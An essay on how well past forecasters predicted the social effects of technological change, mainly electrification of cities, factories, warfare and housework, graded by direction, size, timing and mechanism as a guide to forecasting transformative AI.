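# How well past forecasters foresaw the social effects of electrification, the automobile, nuclear weapons and the internet

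## Two views of the future after a technological change, and how to grade old forecasts

Electric power, the automobile, nuclear weapons and the internet each changed how people worked, where they lived or how states dealt with one another. Before each change or early in it, engineers, novelists, economists and officials wrote down what they expected to follow. Enough time has passed to compare many of their expectations with what happened.

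The English novelist H. G. Wells made one successful forecast and one failed one in *Anticipations* (1902, first published 1901). He expected fast transport to spread out the crowded cities of his day, so that by the year 2000 a Londoner might live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. London did spread roughly as he described, and by 2000 people commuted there daily from towns fifty miles away. In a footnote, Wells wrote that he thought aircraft would work but doubted that they would ever be "a serious modification of transport and communication", partly because unusual motions make people sick and giddy. That forecast failed, since airlines carried more than four billion passengers in 2019.

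The same man made both forecasts in the same year and argued for them in much the same way. Was the success skill or luck? More generally, what, if anything, can people usefully know in advance about life after a large technological change? The question is somewhat urgent now that people ask it about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

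### The two views

One view, the unknowable-horizon claim, is that nobody can say anything useful in advance about how society will look after certain technological changes. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, made this claim about the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he called "a point where our old models must be discarded".

The rival view is that structural predictions hold up even when detailed ones fail. A structural prediction describes a broad pattern that the forecaster derives from costs, incentives, physical limits or strategic position, without naming particular products, firms or dates. A detailed prediction specifies something like a device, a use, an institution, a number or a year. Most forecasts mix the two kinds, so part of grading them is separating the structural claims from the detailed ones.

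The economist Friedrich Hayek used the term "pattern predictions" for something very close to this in a 1964 essay. He explained in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek 1974), that they give "some of the general attributes of the structures that will form themselves" but leave out the individual elements. His example was a market, where prices depend on what every buyer and seller happens to know, and no observer can collect all of that. An economist can therefore state the conditions under which supply will meet demand, but not the prices at which it will do so. Hayek attributed this limit to the missing facts and held that anyone who had them all could easily derive the specific predictions.

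He also insisted that a theory of this kind can be false. He said his own account of unemployment would fail if wages rose generally while the money supply stayed constant and unemployment did not follow. A forecast such as "cities will change" also describes a broad pattern, but no possible history could contradict it. A structural prediction in an old forecast deserves credit only if it ruled out something that informed people at the time thought likely.

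If the unknowable-horizon claim were true of electricity or the car, structural predictions about them should have been no more accurate than guesses. Under the rival view, forecasters should have been right about directions and causes much more often than about numbers and dates.

### What forecasters predict, and how to grade it

A forecaster may predict that a device will work, that it will spread, what it will do directly for its users, or what will happen once many people and institutions have adjusted to it. Faster travel is a first-order effect of the car, because drivers get it at once. Suburbs and traffic jams are second-order effects.

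Wells made all four sorts of prediction about motor vehicles. He assumed that engineers would soon build a light, quiet engine fit for the road. He expected lorries, private cars and motor buses to multiply, and thought a private car would manage three hundred miles or more in a day. From these predictions he concluded that cities would spread out. He also correctly predicted that aircraft would work, but he wrongly thought they would hardly matter for transport, and so missed the later effects of aviation.

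A structural prediction can be right about a second-order effect without specifying every step that leads to it. The scattering of London needed faster travel of some kind, and it did not much matter whether trains, buses or cars provided it. A forecaster who has to predict every step, with an 80 per cent chance of being right at each of the four, given success at the one before, has only about a 41 per cent chance of getting them all right.

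Four grades apply to any forecast, whichever of these things it is about:

- **Direction.** Did things move the way the forecaster said they would?
- **Size.** How close was the predicted amount to the actual one?
- **Timing.** Did it happen when the forecaster said?
- **Mechanism.** Was the cause the forecaster gave the one that actually operated?

The mechanism grade is there to catch luck. Many questions about direction have only two answers, and a coin gets half of them right.

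Wells's forecast about suburbs is a convenient test case because he showed his calculations. He assumed that people will not spend more than about an hour travelling each way between home and work. A city's radius is then the distance they can cover in an hour, which is about four miles on foot, six to eight with horses, and thirty by a cheap train or bus. Because area grows with the square of the radius, a radius of thirty miles gives over 2,800 square miles, and a hundred miles gives about 31,000, nearly the area of Ireland. Even a far larger population would live much less densely in that area. Wells compared four million people on fifty square miles, or 80,000 per square mile, with forty million on 31,000 square miles, or about 1,300 per square mile.

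He was right about the direction. The population of Greater London fell from about 8.6 million in 1939 to under 7 million in the 1980s, while the counties around it grew.

Wells's forecast of London's size is harder to judge. His hundred-mile radius was too generous, since in 2000 the train to London from Birmingham or Bristol, each roughly a hundred miles away, took well over an hour. He allowed people in the outer suburbs a still wider area, reaching to Exeter, which is more than 150 miles from London. He also thought it "fairly safe" to assume that London would pass twenty million people, but he gave no year or boundary for that figure, so the grade depends on which area is counted. The 2001 census counted 7.2 million people in Greater London, which makes him look badly wrong, but about 20.6 million in London, the South East and the East of England together, an area closer to the diffuse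 "urban region" he had in mind.

Wells's timing passes, but only loosely, because he gave "the year 2000, or earlier" for a radius of more than thirty miles, and a deadline a century away is easy to meet. He seems to have been right that the main cause would be faster travel within a fixed daily allowance of time, though electric trains carried many of the passengers he expected to use motor buses on private roads. He also left out the government's role. After the Second World War, planners kept a belt of open land around London, and much of the later growth took place beyond it.

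### Why the grades are uncertain

Few old forecasts allow even this much. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in past forecasts that reached ten years or more ahead, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. He was working for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much to rely on long-range forecasts.

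Vague wording was the first obstacle on his list. A 1964 forecast expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. This could be a forecast of the internet, but Muehlhauser points out that it comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts are clear enough. One from 1972 put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. But even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, and the researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15.

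A grade should also account for how confident the forecaster was. If half of a writer's predictions come true, the writer showed excellent judgement if 50 per cent sure of each, but poor judgement if 90 per cent sure. Early forecasters almost never gave a number. Wells wrote "fairly safe" in some places and "absolutely convinced" in others, which shows that he was surer of some things than of others, but nobody can reliably turn those phrases into percentages.

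A score also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a naive method, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a straight continuation of the trend. If a question has a fixed list of possible answers, forecasts can be compared with random guessing, as in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. Nobody polled the public of 1901 about the suburbs, but Wells recorded a naive forecast that he had once believed himself. London had grown sevenfold in a century, so it would grow sevenfold again, with its people packed into gigantic tenements. That would have taken it from 6.5 million people in 1901 to about 45 million in 2001. The forecast he later made from travel times was more accurate than the trend line on both population and density. This supports structural prediction, though it is a single case.

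As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy. He adds that nobody can say which methods caused the better results, because hardly any study was set up to find out, and that the people, questions and training differ so much between exercises that success in one may be a poor guide to the next. Some of these gaps have started to close. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) graded judgements that reached as far as 25 years ahead, but the gaps will remain for forecasts made in 1900 or 1945.

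### Salesmen, prophets and novelists

Forecasters with little incentive to be accurate often had strong incentives to sell or persuade. An electricity company that describes the home of the future is also selling electricity. A reformer who announces that war has become impossible may be trying to make it so. Wells called his book a "prospectus" and the reader a "prospective shareholder", and he was only half joking, because he openly hoped for a reorganisation of society. Such forecasts can still be right, and they get the same four grades as any others. But they are weaker evidence of what people could foresee, because the forecasters may not have believed them.

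Selection bias is probably a bigger problem. People remember the astonishing hits and ridiculous misses but forget most of the forecasts in between, so studying the remembered ones gives a distorted picture. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who think long-range forecasting is possible list a few prescient examples, while those who think it hopeless list a few blunders. The examples of the suburbs and the aircraft at the start of this section are open to the same objection. One remedy is to choose forecasters for some reason other than their record. Holden Karnofsky describes one attempt in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to examine the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their science fiction and not simply for having been right.

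The choice of technologies also introduces a bias. Electricity, the car, nuclear weapons and the internet all turned out to be important, so grading forecasts about them favors early enthusiasts. Wells was also enthusiastic about moving platforms, which he imagined carrying passengers around London in place of underground trains, but a study of famous technologies would omit that forecast.

Hindsight distorts the grading of old forecasts. Someone who knows about the internet finds it in the 1964 sentence about data storage much more easily than a reader in 1964 could have. Ideally the grader would know nothing of what came later, and researchers have recently tried to build something like such a grader. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a language model only on text from before 1913, because in an ordinary model "any apparent foresight could simply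 be memorized hindsight". Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, did the same with text from before 1931. They then measured how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were under their model, in bits per byte of text. Improbability rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

In principle this could supply the missing baseline, a measure of how predictable an event was from earlier writing, but it does not do so yet. A description full of new words will score as improbable even if people had long expected the event. The filtering is also imperfect, so the 1930 model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

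A forecast can also defeat itself by changing what people do. Wells listed the "wheat warning" of the chemist William Crookes among the few serious forecasts of his time. In 1898 Crookes said that the world would run short of wheat by the 1930s unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Chemists learned how, a German factory was producing it by 1913, and the shortage never came. Crookes should not be marked wrong, because he stated the condition. But most warnings leave the condition out, so any failed forecaster can claim that people listened. That claim deserves credit only where there is evidence that somebody acted on the warning. Even Crookes's case is hard to judge, because the German chemists also had commercial reasons. It is much harder to judge whether warnings of nuclear war helped prevent one.

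Much of what people wrote about the future was fiction. Wells knew of over a hundred such books and pamphlets but only a handful of serious forecasts, and he thought fiction could never forecast properly. A story has to be definite, so it "permits of no open alternatives", and many authors were really writing satire or warnings about their own day. A novelist who describes a terrible weapon may not expect anyone to build it. *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), written for Arb, grades Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein on their nonfiction predictions. The same rule suits earlier writers, so a scene from a novel should be graded only if its author made the same claim outside the story. The novels still belong in the record, labelled as fiction, as evidence of what someone could imagine.

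## Electric power in factories and cities

The first public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. Over the next fifty years, many writers predicted that electricity would scatter industry across the countryside and empty the crowded cities. Steam power had concentrated industry because a large engine burned much less coal per horsepower than a small one, and shafts and belts could carry its power no further than the next building. A manufacturer who wanted cheap power therefore needed a big engine with many machines packed around it, and the workers had to live near the machines. An electric wire could carry power for miles. The forecasters reasoned that if a village workshop could buy power as cheaply as a city factory, industry would no longer need to crowd people together, and they expected people to spread out.

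This was a structural prediction, and a bold one, because cities in every industrial country were growing at the time.

### The dispersal forecast

The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin (1912) wrote in *Fields, Factories and Workshops* that distributing electricity from a central station invalidated the usual argument for big factories, that a horsepower costs less from a big engine. He called "the scattering of industries over the country" the next step, to follow as soon as people could reorganise society. In the preface, he reported that this scattering had already begun, with small trades growing in villages that had water power and in cities where the machinery that lit the streets by night powered motors by day.

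A 1906 article in Popular Science Monthly predicted decentralization in the United States. It argued that steam had created the modern city and that electricity was now removing some of the causes of crowding, so "the age of decentralization is just ahead". It predicted that migration to the cities was near its peak and that people would start to drift back to rural districts. It also predicted that suburbs would take a growing share of the city's population, helped by trolleys and telephones.

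The idea was most popular in the early 1920s. The historian Thomas Hughes describes several versions in *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* (Invention & Technology). Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, told the state legislature in 1925 that electric power could reverse the concentration of industry and the growth of slums. His plan, called Giant Power, would have put very large power stations beside the coal mines in the west of the state. High-voltage lines would have carried the power to the industrial east, with branches to small towns and farms on the way. The legislature blocked the plan (Sholdice, 2014, *It is the finest piece of government work that I know of*).

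Henry Ford wanted to "break up cities", and by 1924 he had a string of small factories on dammed streams near Detroit, where workers used electric machine tools to make parts for his cars. Seventeen men made screws and carburettor parts in a converted flour mill at Nankin, and 350 made valves at Northville. Ford let them off at planting and harvest so that they could also farm. He generated electricity at each dam because he thought long wires lost too much power. The four villages for which Hughes gives staff numbers employed 542 people in total, while Ford's River Rouge works, which took in parts from the villages, employed roughly 100,000 by the end of the decade. Ford said that his costs were lower in the villages, but Hughes thinks the villages would probably have shown a loss if Ford had counted his unused property and unfinished projects.

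The critic Lewis Mumford made the most ambitious version of the forecast in *Technics and Civilization* (1934). He expected small automated plants, run by skilled technicians in pleasant places, to replace the big-city factory. He also expected industrial power to pass from the coal countries of Europe and North America to Asia, Africa and South America, because they had more water power. He was partly right about where industry would go, since much of it did move to Asia, but it ran mainly on coal there.

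### What happened to the cities

About 40 per cent of Americans lived in towns and cities in 1900, and about 56 per cent did in 1930. A forecast that extended the existing trend would have been more accurate than the forecasts of a return to the land.

Electricity helped cities grow. Hughes points out that electric lifts and indoor lighting made tall buildings practical, and that electric railways and subways brought more workers into the centre every morning. In California and elsewhere, transmission lines carried power across great distances, as the forecasters had predicted, but they carried it from remote areas into the growing cities.

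Subways packed workplaces together but also let people live farther from them. Manhattan's population fell from 2.33 million in 1910 to 1.87 million in 1930, while New York City's as a whole rose from 4.8 million to 6.9 million. *Popular Science Monthly* was therefore right about the suburbs, though wrong about the drift back to the country.

Hughes blames the failure of the larger forecast on technological determinism, the belief that technology advances in an orderly way and society conforms to it. In his account, the people and institutions with a stake in cities and large factories used electricity for their own purposes, and they did not want the industrial city to end. Private utilities also neglected the countryside because lines to farms made little money. Morris Cooke, who had directed the Giant Power survey, gives some support for this last point in *Electrifying the Countryside*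 (1935). He reported that only a tenth of American farms had power from a central station in 1930, and he blamed utilities for treating farmers as small household customers rather than as people who might buy power for work.

Industry and people did not disperse once somebody else paid for the wires, so private owners' interests were not the whole explanation. The federal government began to finance rural lines in the mid-1930s, and by the mid-1950s more than nine in ten American farms had electricity. The farm population still roughly halved between 1940 and 1960, largely because tractors and other machines replaced farm workers. The Soviet Union had no private factory owners to resist dispersal, but *Networked socialism* (Levy, 2016) notes that its electrification put industry first and that officials sidelined proposals for small rural networks. Soviet planners also favored large factories,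 so this case fits the part of Hughes's explanation about institutions but not the part about profit.

A simpler explanation is that power was only one of several reasons why factories clustered. They also needed railway yards, suppliers, skilled workers and buyers. Kropotkin knew this. He had studied small trades across Europe and concluded that they usually failed because they could not organise the sale of their goods or buy materials cheaply. The cutlers of Sheffield, for example, already rented workshops with power from a central engine. Kropotkin thought that a big factory might make knives no more cheaply than they did, but would still earn more because it could buy iron and coal for less and sell more easily. If so, cheap power alone could not have saved the small workshop. His forecast for industry therefore depended on a political forecast that cooperatives would solve the selling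 problem.

The forecasters were right that electricity removed one constraint on where factories could go, but they expected too much from this because the other constraints remained. Factories would not necessarily scatter just because they no longer had to cluster, especially since electricity also made crowding easier. The forecasters could have noticed this at the time, since London had an electric underground railway by 1890 and New York opened its subway in 1904.

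Factories did move out of cities later, once they had motor trucks. The truck is an example of a complement, a further invention, skill, building or rule that a technology needs before its main effects appear. A plant that used trucks did not need to be near a railway yard or a dock. It could spread out in a single-storey building on cheap land, where electric motors let its owner arrange the machines in whatever order suited the work. Much of American manufacturing left the inner cities in the decades after the Second World War. Detroit's population fell from 1.85 million in 1950 to about 950,000 in 2000, though many of those who left moved to suburbs built around the car. It is hard to say how much electricity contributed to these changes. The dispersal forecast deserves partial credit for direction, but it was several decades too early and left out the truck, which was probably the most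 important invention for dispersal.

The social hopes did much worse. Most people who left the cities went to suburbs, and hardly any divided their year between a workshop and a field. Levy describes a different hope, held by Charles Steinmetz, a socialist who became a leading engineer at General Electric. Because electricity is hard to store, producers and consumers have to coordinate closely, and Steinmetz thought this would bring a socialist economy nearer. He was right that a grid needs constant coordination, but private companies proved able to provide it.

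Pinchot's gloomy forecast was more accurate than his hopeful one. He warned the legislature in 1925 that private companies would join their networks across state lines into a monopoly that no single state could regulate. He called it an "evil spider". He based this forecast on the owners' incentives and the limits of state law. By the early 1930s a handful of holding companies controlled most of the private electricity industry, and Congress passed a law in 1935 to break them up. This forecast was easier to make than the hopeful one, though, because the mergers had already begun.

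### Inside the factory

The engineers who put motors into factories asked the narrower question of how to get power from the engine to the machines. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Warren Devine (1983) traced their discussions through the technical journals and meetings of the time.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran from those down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work called for. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafts and belts, and thousands of drip oilers that workers had to fill.

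Electricity changed this system in three steps:

- **Electric line-shaft drive.** The owner replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
- **Group drive.** Each group of machines got its own motor and a short shaft, so workers could stop one group while the others ran. General Electric's plant at Schenectady had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each.
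- **Unit drive.** Each machine got its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

At first, the companies that sold motors promised savings on coal. Group drive typically did save 20 to 25 per cent of it, mainly because shafts no longer had to turn for idle machines. But energy usually made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a finished product, so a 25 per cent saving on fuel cut the total cost by about 0.125 to 0.75 per cent, which was too little to justify rebuilding a factory.

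The large gain was in output. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. If output rises by 25 per cent while spending on labour, machines and buildings stays the same, those costs fall by a fifth per unit (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). If they make up half of the total cost, and materials the other half, the product becomes 10 per cent cheaper, a saving about thirteen times the best case for fuel.

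Devine traces the extra output to several causes. Owners could place machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less. Removing the belts made room for overhead cranes and improved light and air. Machines also ran at steadier speeds, and a firm could extend its building without redesigning the shafts. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old system.

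Crocker's figure probably overstates the typical gain. He had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and manufacturers pleased with their motors may have been more eager to report results. But even a third of the gain he reported would have been worth several times the fuel saving.

In the 1890s most engineers advised against separate motors for any but the largest machines, because unit drive could need five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Many owners bought motors to save coal and then discovered the other benefits. Once engineers had some experience, though, they made good forecasts. At an 1895 meeting one of them predicted that small electric cranes would greatly speed up the handling of materials, and by 1912 another writer thought this too obvious to need comment. In 1904 an engineer named G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines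 would soon have their own motors. He was right, but the change took about twenty years. F. B. Duncan gave part of the reason in the same year, when he said that electric operation would make no permanent advance until manufacturers completely redesigned their machine tools around the motor.

These engineers had an easier task than Kropotkin or Pinchot. They were predicting how factory owners would use a device they had already seen in operation, and the owners had a strong incentive to use it that way. Some were still wrong. An engineer at General Electric was recommending group drive for many uses as late as 1926.

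### Why the gains took until the 1920s

A factory first used electricity to drive machinery in about 1883. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power capacity that drove American factory machines in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. The diffusion lag, measured from first use to half of capacity, was therefore about 36 years. Productivity took as long to respond. According to Devine's figures, manufacturing output per hour of work rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 per cent over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, also began to rise after 1919.

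Before unit drive could spread, toolmakers had to redesign their machines, as Duncan had said, and power companies had to supply cheap current. The companies could do so on a large scale only after they adopted the steam turbine. In 1909 most factory motors still ran on electricity generated in the factory, but by 1919 most ran on purchased electricity. Owners were also reluctant to scrap equipment that still worked, so unit drive spread mainly through new factories. One shoe factory in Maine kept a motor turning its old line shafts until 1962.

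In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, another economist, used the history of electrification to explain why. In *Computer and Dynamo* and a much-cited short article of 1990, he compared computers with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. He thought weak productivity figures were to be expected in the early decades of such a technology, because firms first have to learn how to use it and invest in everything that goes with it. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, explains that productivity may even seem to fall at first, because firms are spending money that does not yet raise output.

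David's reading looked correct for about ten years. American labour productivity had grown by around 1.5 per cent a year since 1973, and from 1995 to 2004 it grew by about 3 per cent a year. Growth then slowed to roughly its earlier rate, even though firms kept buying computers and reorganising around them. David was right that weak productivity growth in the 1980s did not mean computers were useless. But the boom was shorter than the comparison with electrification might have suggested, and some of it came from rapid improvements in how computers were made.

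This kind of argument is also hard to refute unless its supporters say how long the lag should last, because they can explain any disappointing figure by saying that the gains are still to come. David stressed that such transitions are contingent and depend on their own past, which is a good reason not to give a date.

Even the electrical half of the comparison is open to some doubt. In *Engines of Power*, the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021) accept the account of a long delay, but they cite Ristuccia and Solomou, who compared five industrial countries and questioned whether electrification raised productivity much. They add that newer work by Petralia, who measured adoption by patents instead of electricity use, suggests that the benefits were general.

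### Electric weapons

Electricity also inspired forecasts about war, most of them about weapons, and Ding and Dafoe collected several. An 1889 journal imagined engines that would give enemy soldiers electric shocks "of infinite variety". R. J. Gatling, the inventor of the Gatling gun, pictured an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace. In 1911 *Technical World* magazine predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would burn everything in their path for hundreds of miles, and that guns would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow.

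None of these weapons appeared. The engineer Nikola Tesla came closer in 1900, when he proposed machines that would fight by remote control. Armies now use drones in large numbers, so his main error was the timing.

Electricity changed war mainly through communication and control. Telegraphs helped the Prussian army mobilise quickly in 1870, and searchlights helped guard forts and harbours at night. By 1914 about half the ships in the British battle fleet could each fire their guns together from one central trigger. In the First World War, British radio intelligence broke German codes and tracked submarines, and some historians consider this intelligence the most important single factor in the defeat of the U-boats.

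Electricity also affected war indirectly, by enabling factories to produce far more weapons. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe attribute such surges to cheap and plentiful electricity, though wartime spending must also have contributed a great deal. None of the forecasters they quote on electric weapons considered how electricity would increase factory output.

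Ding and Dafoe think that electricity's military effects were very hard to foresee. Electricity is what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere and depends on many other inventions. Its military effects came from many applications combined, several of which nobody had yet invented. The career of Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, partly supports their view. In 1886 he correctly predicted that warships would soon have complete electrical systems, with dynamos feeding lights, searchlights and motors. In 1904, however, he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", the same year that the Russians jammed the radios of Japanese battleships.

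But Fiske's forecast about ships, which extended uses he already understood, held up well. Other broad forecasts also did better than those about death rays. A writer in *Nature* said in 1877 that any soldier or sailor who wanted to succeed must be "something of an electrician". By May 1945 the British army's corps for maintaining electrical and mechanical equipment had 158,000 members.

The idea of a death ray led to one useful invention, radar. In the 1930s, rumours that Germany had such a weapon worried the British Air Ministry, which asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to investigate. He thought such a ray unlikely and turned to the "less unpromising" problem of using radio waves to detect aircraft. Radar relied on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz had demonstrated in 1888. During the Second World War, the main American office for military research spent $128 million of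 its $457 million budget on radar and ways to defeat it, more than on anything else.

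## Electricity in the home and the promise of less housework

Forecasters also expected electricity to change the home, mostly by cutting housework. The inventor Thomas Edison, whose company had opened the New York power station of 1882, made this forecast in *The Woman of the Future* (Edison, 1912), an interview for the magazine *Good Housekeeping*. He said that the housewife of the future would be "neither a slave to servants nor herself a drudge", but a "domestic engineer" with electricity at her service. Her home would need less attention, and much of women's energy would go into "broader, more constructive fields".

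Edison's forecast combined four predictions, each expected to lead to the next. Households would get electric machines, the machines would do the heavy work, housework would take less time, and women would use the time saved in a wider role. Even the prediction about time can be checked, because researchers began surveying American housewives about their hours at about the time of the interview.

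### Who was making the promise

Edison was repeating a promise that was about thirty years old. *Electrical futures past* (Gooday, 2005) traces it through the novels and magazines of the 1880s and 1890s. In John Macnie's *The Diothas* (1883), electric machines have made servants unnecessary and people work three hours a day, but the story takes place in the 96th century. Edward Bellamy's bestseller *Looking Backward* (1888) is set much sooner, in 2000. Every home in it has electricity, and public kitchens and laundries do the cooking and washing. Both books are fiction, but Bellamy told a Boston newspaper that he seriously meant his as a forecast, so it is fair to judge it as one.

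Engineers soon made similar claims in magazine articles. In 1890 A. E. Kennelly described electric carpet sweepers and a little train that would bring meals to the table. James Gordon wrote in 1892 that "most manual labour will become unnecessary". Both men had a commercial interest in such predictions. Kennelly was Edison's senior electrician, and Edison's company needed customers who would use electricity for more than lamps. Gordon was a consultant looking for electrical projects. *The Spectator* complained in 1891 that scientific authorities were building "conjectural possibilities" on discoveries they only half understood.

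Macnie and Bellamy imagined much the same future without having any electricity to sell, so salesmanship was not the only reason people believed in it. But Gooday thinks this kind of writing persuaded many householders to buy. The forecast that electric machines would spread was therefore partly self-fulfilling. A correct forecast about hours of housework would be stronger evidence of foresight, because advertising cannot reduce the time that washing takes.

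### The machines and the drudgery

The machines did spread. According to the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan in *Less Work For Mother?* (Invention & Technology), slightly more than half of the households in Zanesville, Ohio, owned a vacuum cleaner by 1926, and about a quarter had an electric washer. She also reports that by 1941, 52 per cent of all American households had a washer at home or in their apartment building.

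Housework was hard physical work before electrification. Only 24 per cent of American houses had running water in 1890. Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu write in *Engines of Liberation* (2005) that the average household carried seven tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water a year. That is about 25 gallons, or roughly 200 pounds, of water a day.

In 1945–46, a federal agency timed twelve farm wives doing laundry with and without electrical equipment. Without it, one of them, a Mrs. Verett, needed about four hours to wash a 38-pound load and four and a half hours to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, and a new water system, the washing took 41 minutes and the ironing an hour and three quarters. She also walked about a tenth as far. This is one woman's result, and a trade magazine for appliance dealers published it, but a saving of about 70 per cent is too large to explain by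 favourable reporting alone.

Cowan doubts that appliances saved housewives much time, but she agrees that they ended the drudgery. Edison was right about this too, although water pipes and gas stoves also helped end it.

### Hours of housework

The most thorough time estimates are in Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (2008). Where she could, she used diaries in which people record what they are doing every five to fifteen minutes. Surveys that ask how long people usually spend on things are much less reliable. In several of them, the answers added up to between 187 and 250 hours a week, more than the 168 hours in a week.

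For the early decades, Ramey's main source was week-long diaries that US government-funded researchers collected from more than 3,000 housewives, starting in the 1920s. The women averaged about 52 hours a week of cooking, cleaning, laundry, shopping, childcare and household management. Many of them lived on farms, so they did not represent the whole country. To correct for this, Ramey used the published tables from one group of several hundred diaries to estimate how hours varied with family and schooling. A woman with no children and at least some high school education did about 44 hours a week. A baby under one added 17 hours, a youngest child between one and five added almost seven, and each child of six or older added almost two. Electricity and plumbing made no measurable difference. Ramey then applied these estimates to census data on American families.

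She estimated that women aged 18 to 64, employed or not, did 47 hours of housework a week in 1900, 41 in 1965 and 29 in 2005. Compared with 1900, men of the same ages did seven more hours a week in 1965 and 13 more in 2005. The average across the whole population, including children and the elderly, rose slightly, from 16.4 hours to 18.5, partly because children, who do little housework, had become a smaller share of the population.

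In 1920 the *Ladies' Home Journal* claimed that appliances could save a family of four 18.5 hours of housework a week. Women's average weekly housework did fall by 18 hours, but this took until 2005, and two thirds of the fall came after 1965. The match is probably a coincidence, since families had also become smaller and men were doing more housework.

Ramey's figure for 1900 is weaker than her later ones because she had no diaries from that year and assumed that housework depended on family and schooling in the same way as in the 1920s. Any time that appliances saved before the 1920s would therefore not appear in her estimates. The nearest check is a survey of sixty fairly prosperous Pennsylvania families from 1912–14, in which housewives estimated their own work at 56 hours a week. Her evidence for the years between the 1920s and 1965 is much better. When she used a national survey from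 1965 to predict the hours of the 1920s housewives, she got 51.8 hours, compared with the 52.7 they had recorded.

Greenwood and colleagues describe a far larger fall in the time spent on meals, laundry and cleaning, from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975. They took these figures from the economist Stanley Lebergott. Ramey checked Lebergott's sources and found that he had used the wrong table from the Pennsylvania survey. That table combined the housewife's work with that of servants and relatives, for a total of 102 hours. Lebergott's other source was a hypothetical example by the activist Charlotte Gilman. Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner (2024) still repeat both figures in *The Household Equipment Revolution*.

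Gershuny and Harms (2016) pose a more serious challenge in *Housework now takes much less time*. They recovered many of the original government diaries from the National Archives, matched over 93 per cent of the women to census records, and compared the diaries with later ones, covering 85 years in all. The time rural women spent cooking and cleaning kept falling, though more time on childcare and shopping offset part of the fall. Gershuny and Harms attribute most of these shifts to changes in behaviour, partly because of labour-saving machines, and not to smaller families or paid jobs.

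Much of this disagreement is about which tasks to count and which years to compare. Ramey includes childcare and shopping in her totals, and she too found that housewives in the 1960s spent less time on food and clothing than those in the 1920s. She attributes the small decline before 1965 to family size and education, but she could not explain the sharp drop over the next ten years that way. Gershuny and Harms cover both periods together. If "housework" means cooking and cleaning, Edison was right that it would shrink. But he said the home as a whole would need less attention, and for about fifty years after the interview it needed nearly as much as before.

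### Where the saved time went

Cowan's explanation starts with the decline in servants, from about 91 per thousand American households in 1910 to 58 in 1920. New limits on immigration reduced the number further in the 1920s. In better-off homes, the housewife did with a vacuum cleaner what a maid had done with a broom. General Electric advertised in 1918 that the vacuum cleaner was better than a maid because it did not quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages. One wife told researchers in the 1920s, "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid." Ramey estimates that servants' work, averaged over all households, fell from eight hours a week per household in 1900 to one hour by 1950. Much of the labour that the machines saved in these homes had been done by servants. Edison had correctly predicted that housewives would stop depending on servants, but he did not ask who would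 take over the servants' work.

Work that families had paid others to do also came back into the home. Many households, including some poor ones, had hired a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry. Once a family had bought a washing machine, the housewife's labour seemed free, and the laundries lost their customers. Bellamy had expected the opposite, that public laundries would replace washday at home. Cars had a similar effect, because shops stopped delivering when customers could drive.

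Standards of cleanliness also rose. Families beat their rugs twice a year when they had to carry them outside, but vacuumed them every week. They changed both sheets instead of one, and teenagers put on clean underwear every day instead of every weekend. The economist Joel Mokyr adds that people were learning about germs and nutrition in these decades, so they had a new reason to want a cleaner house.

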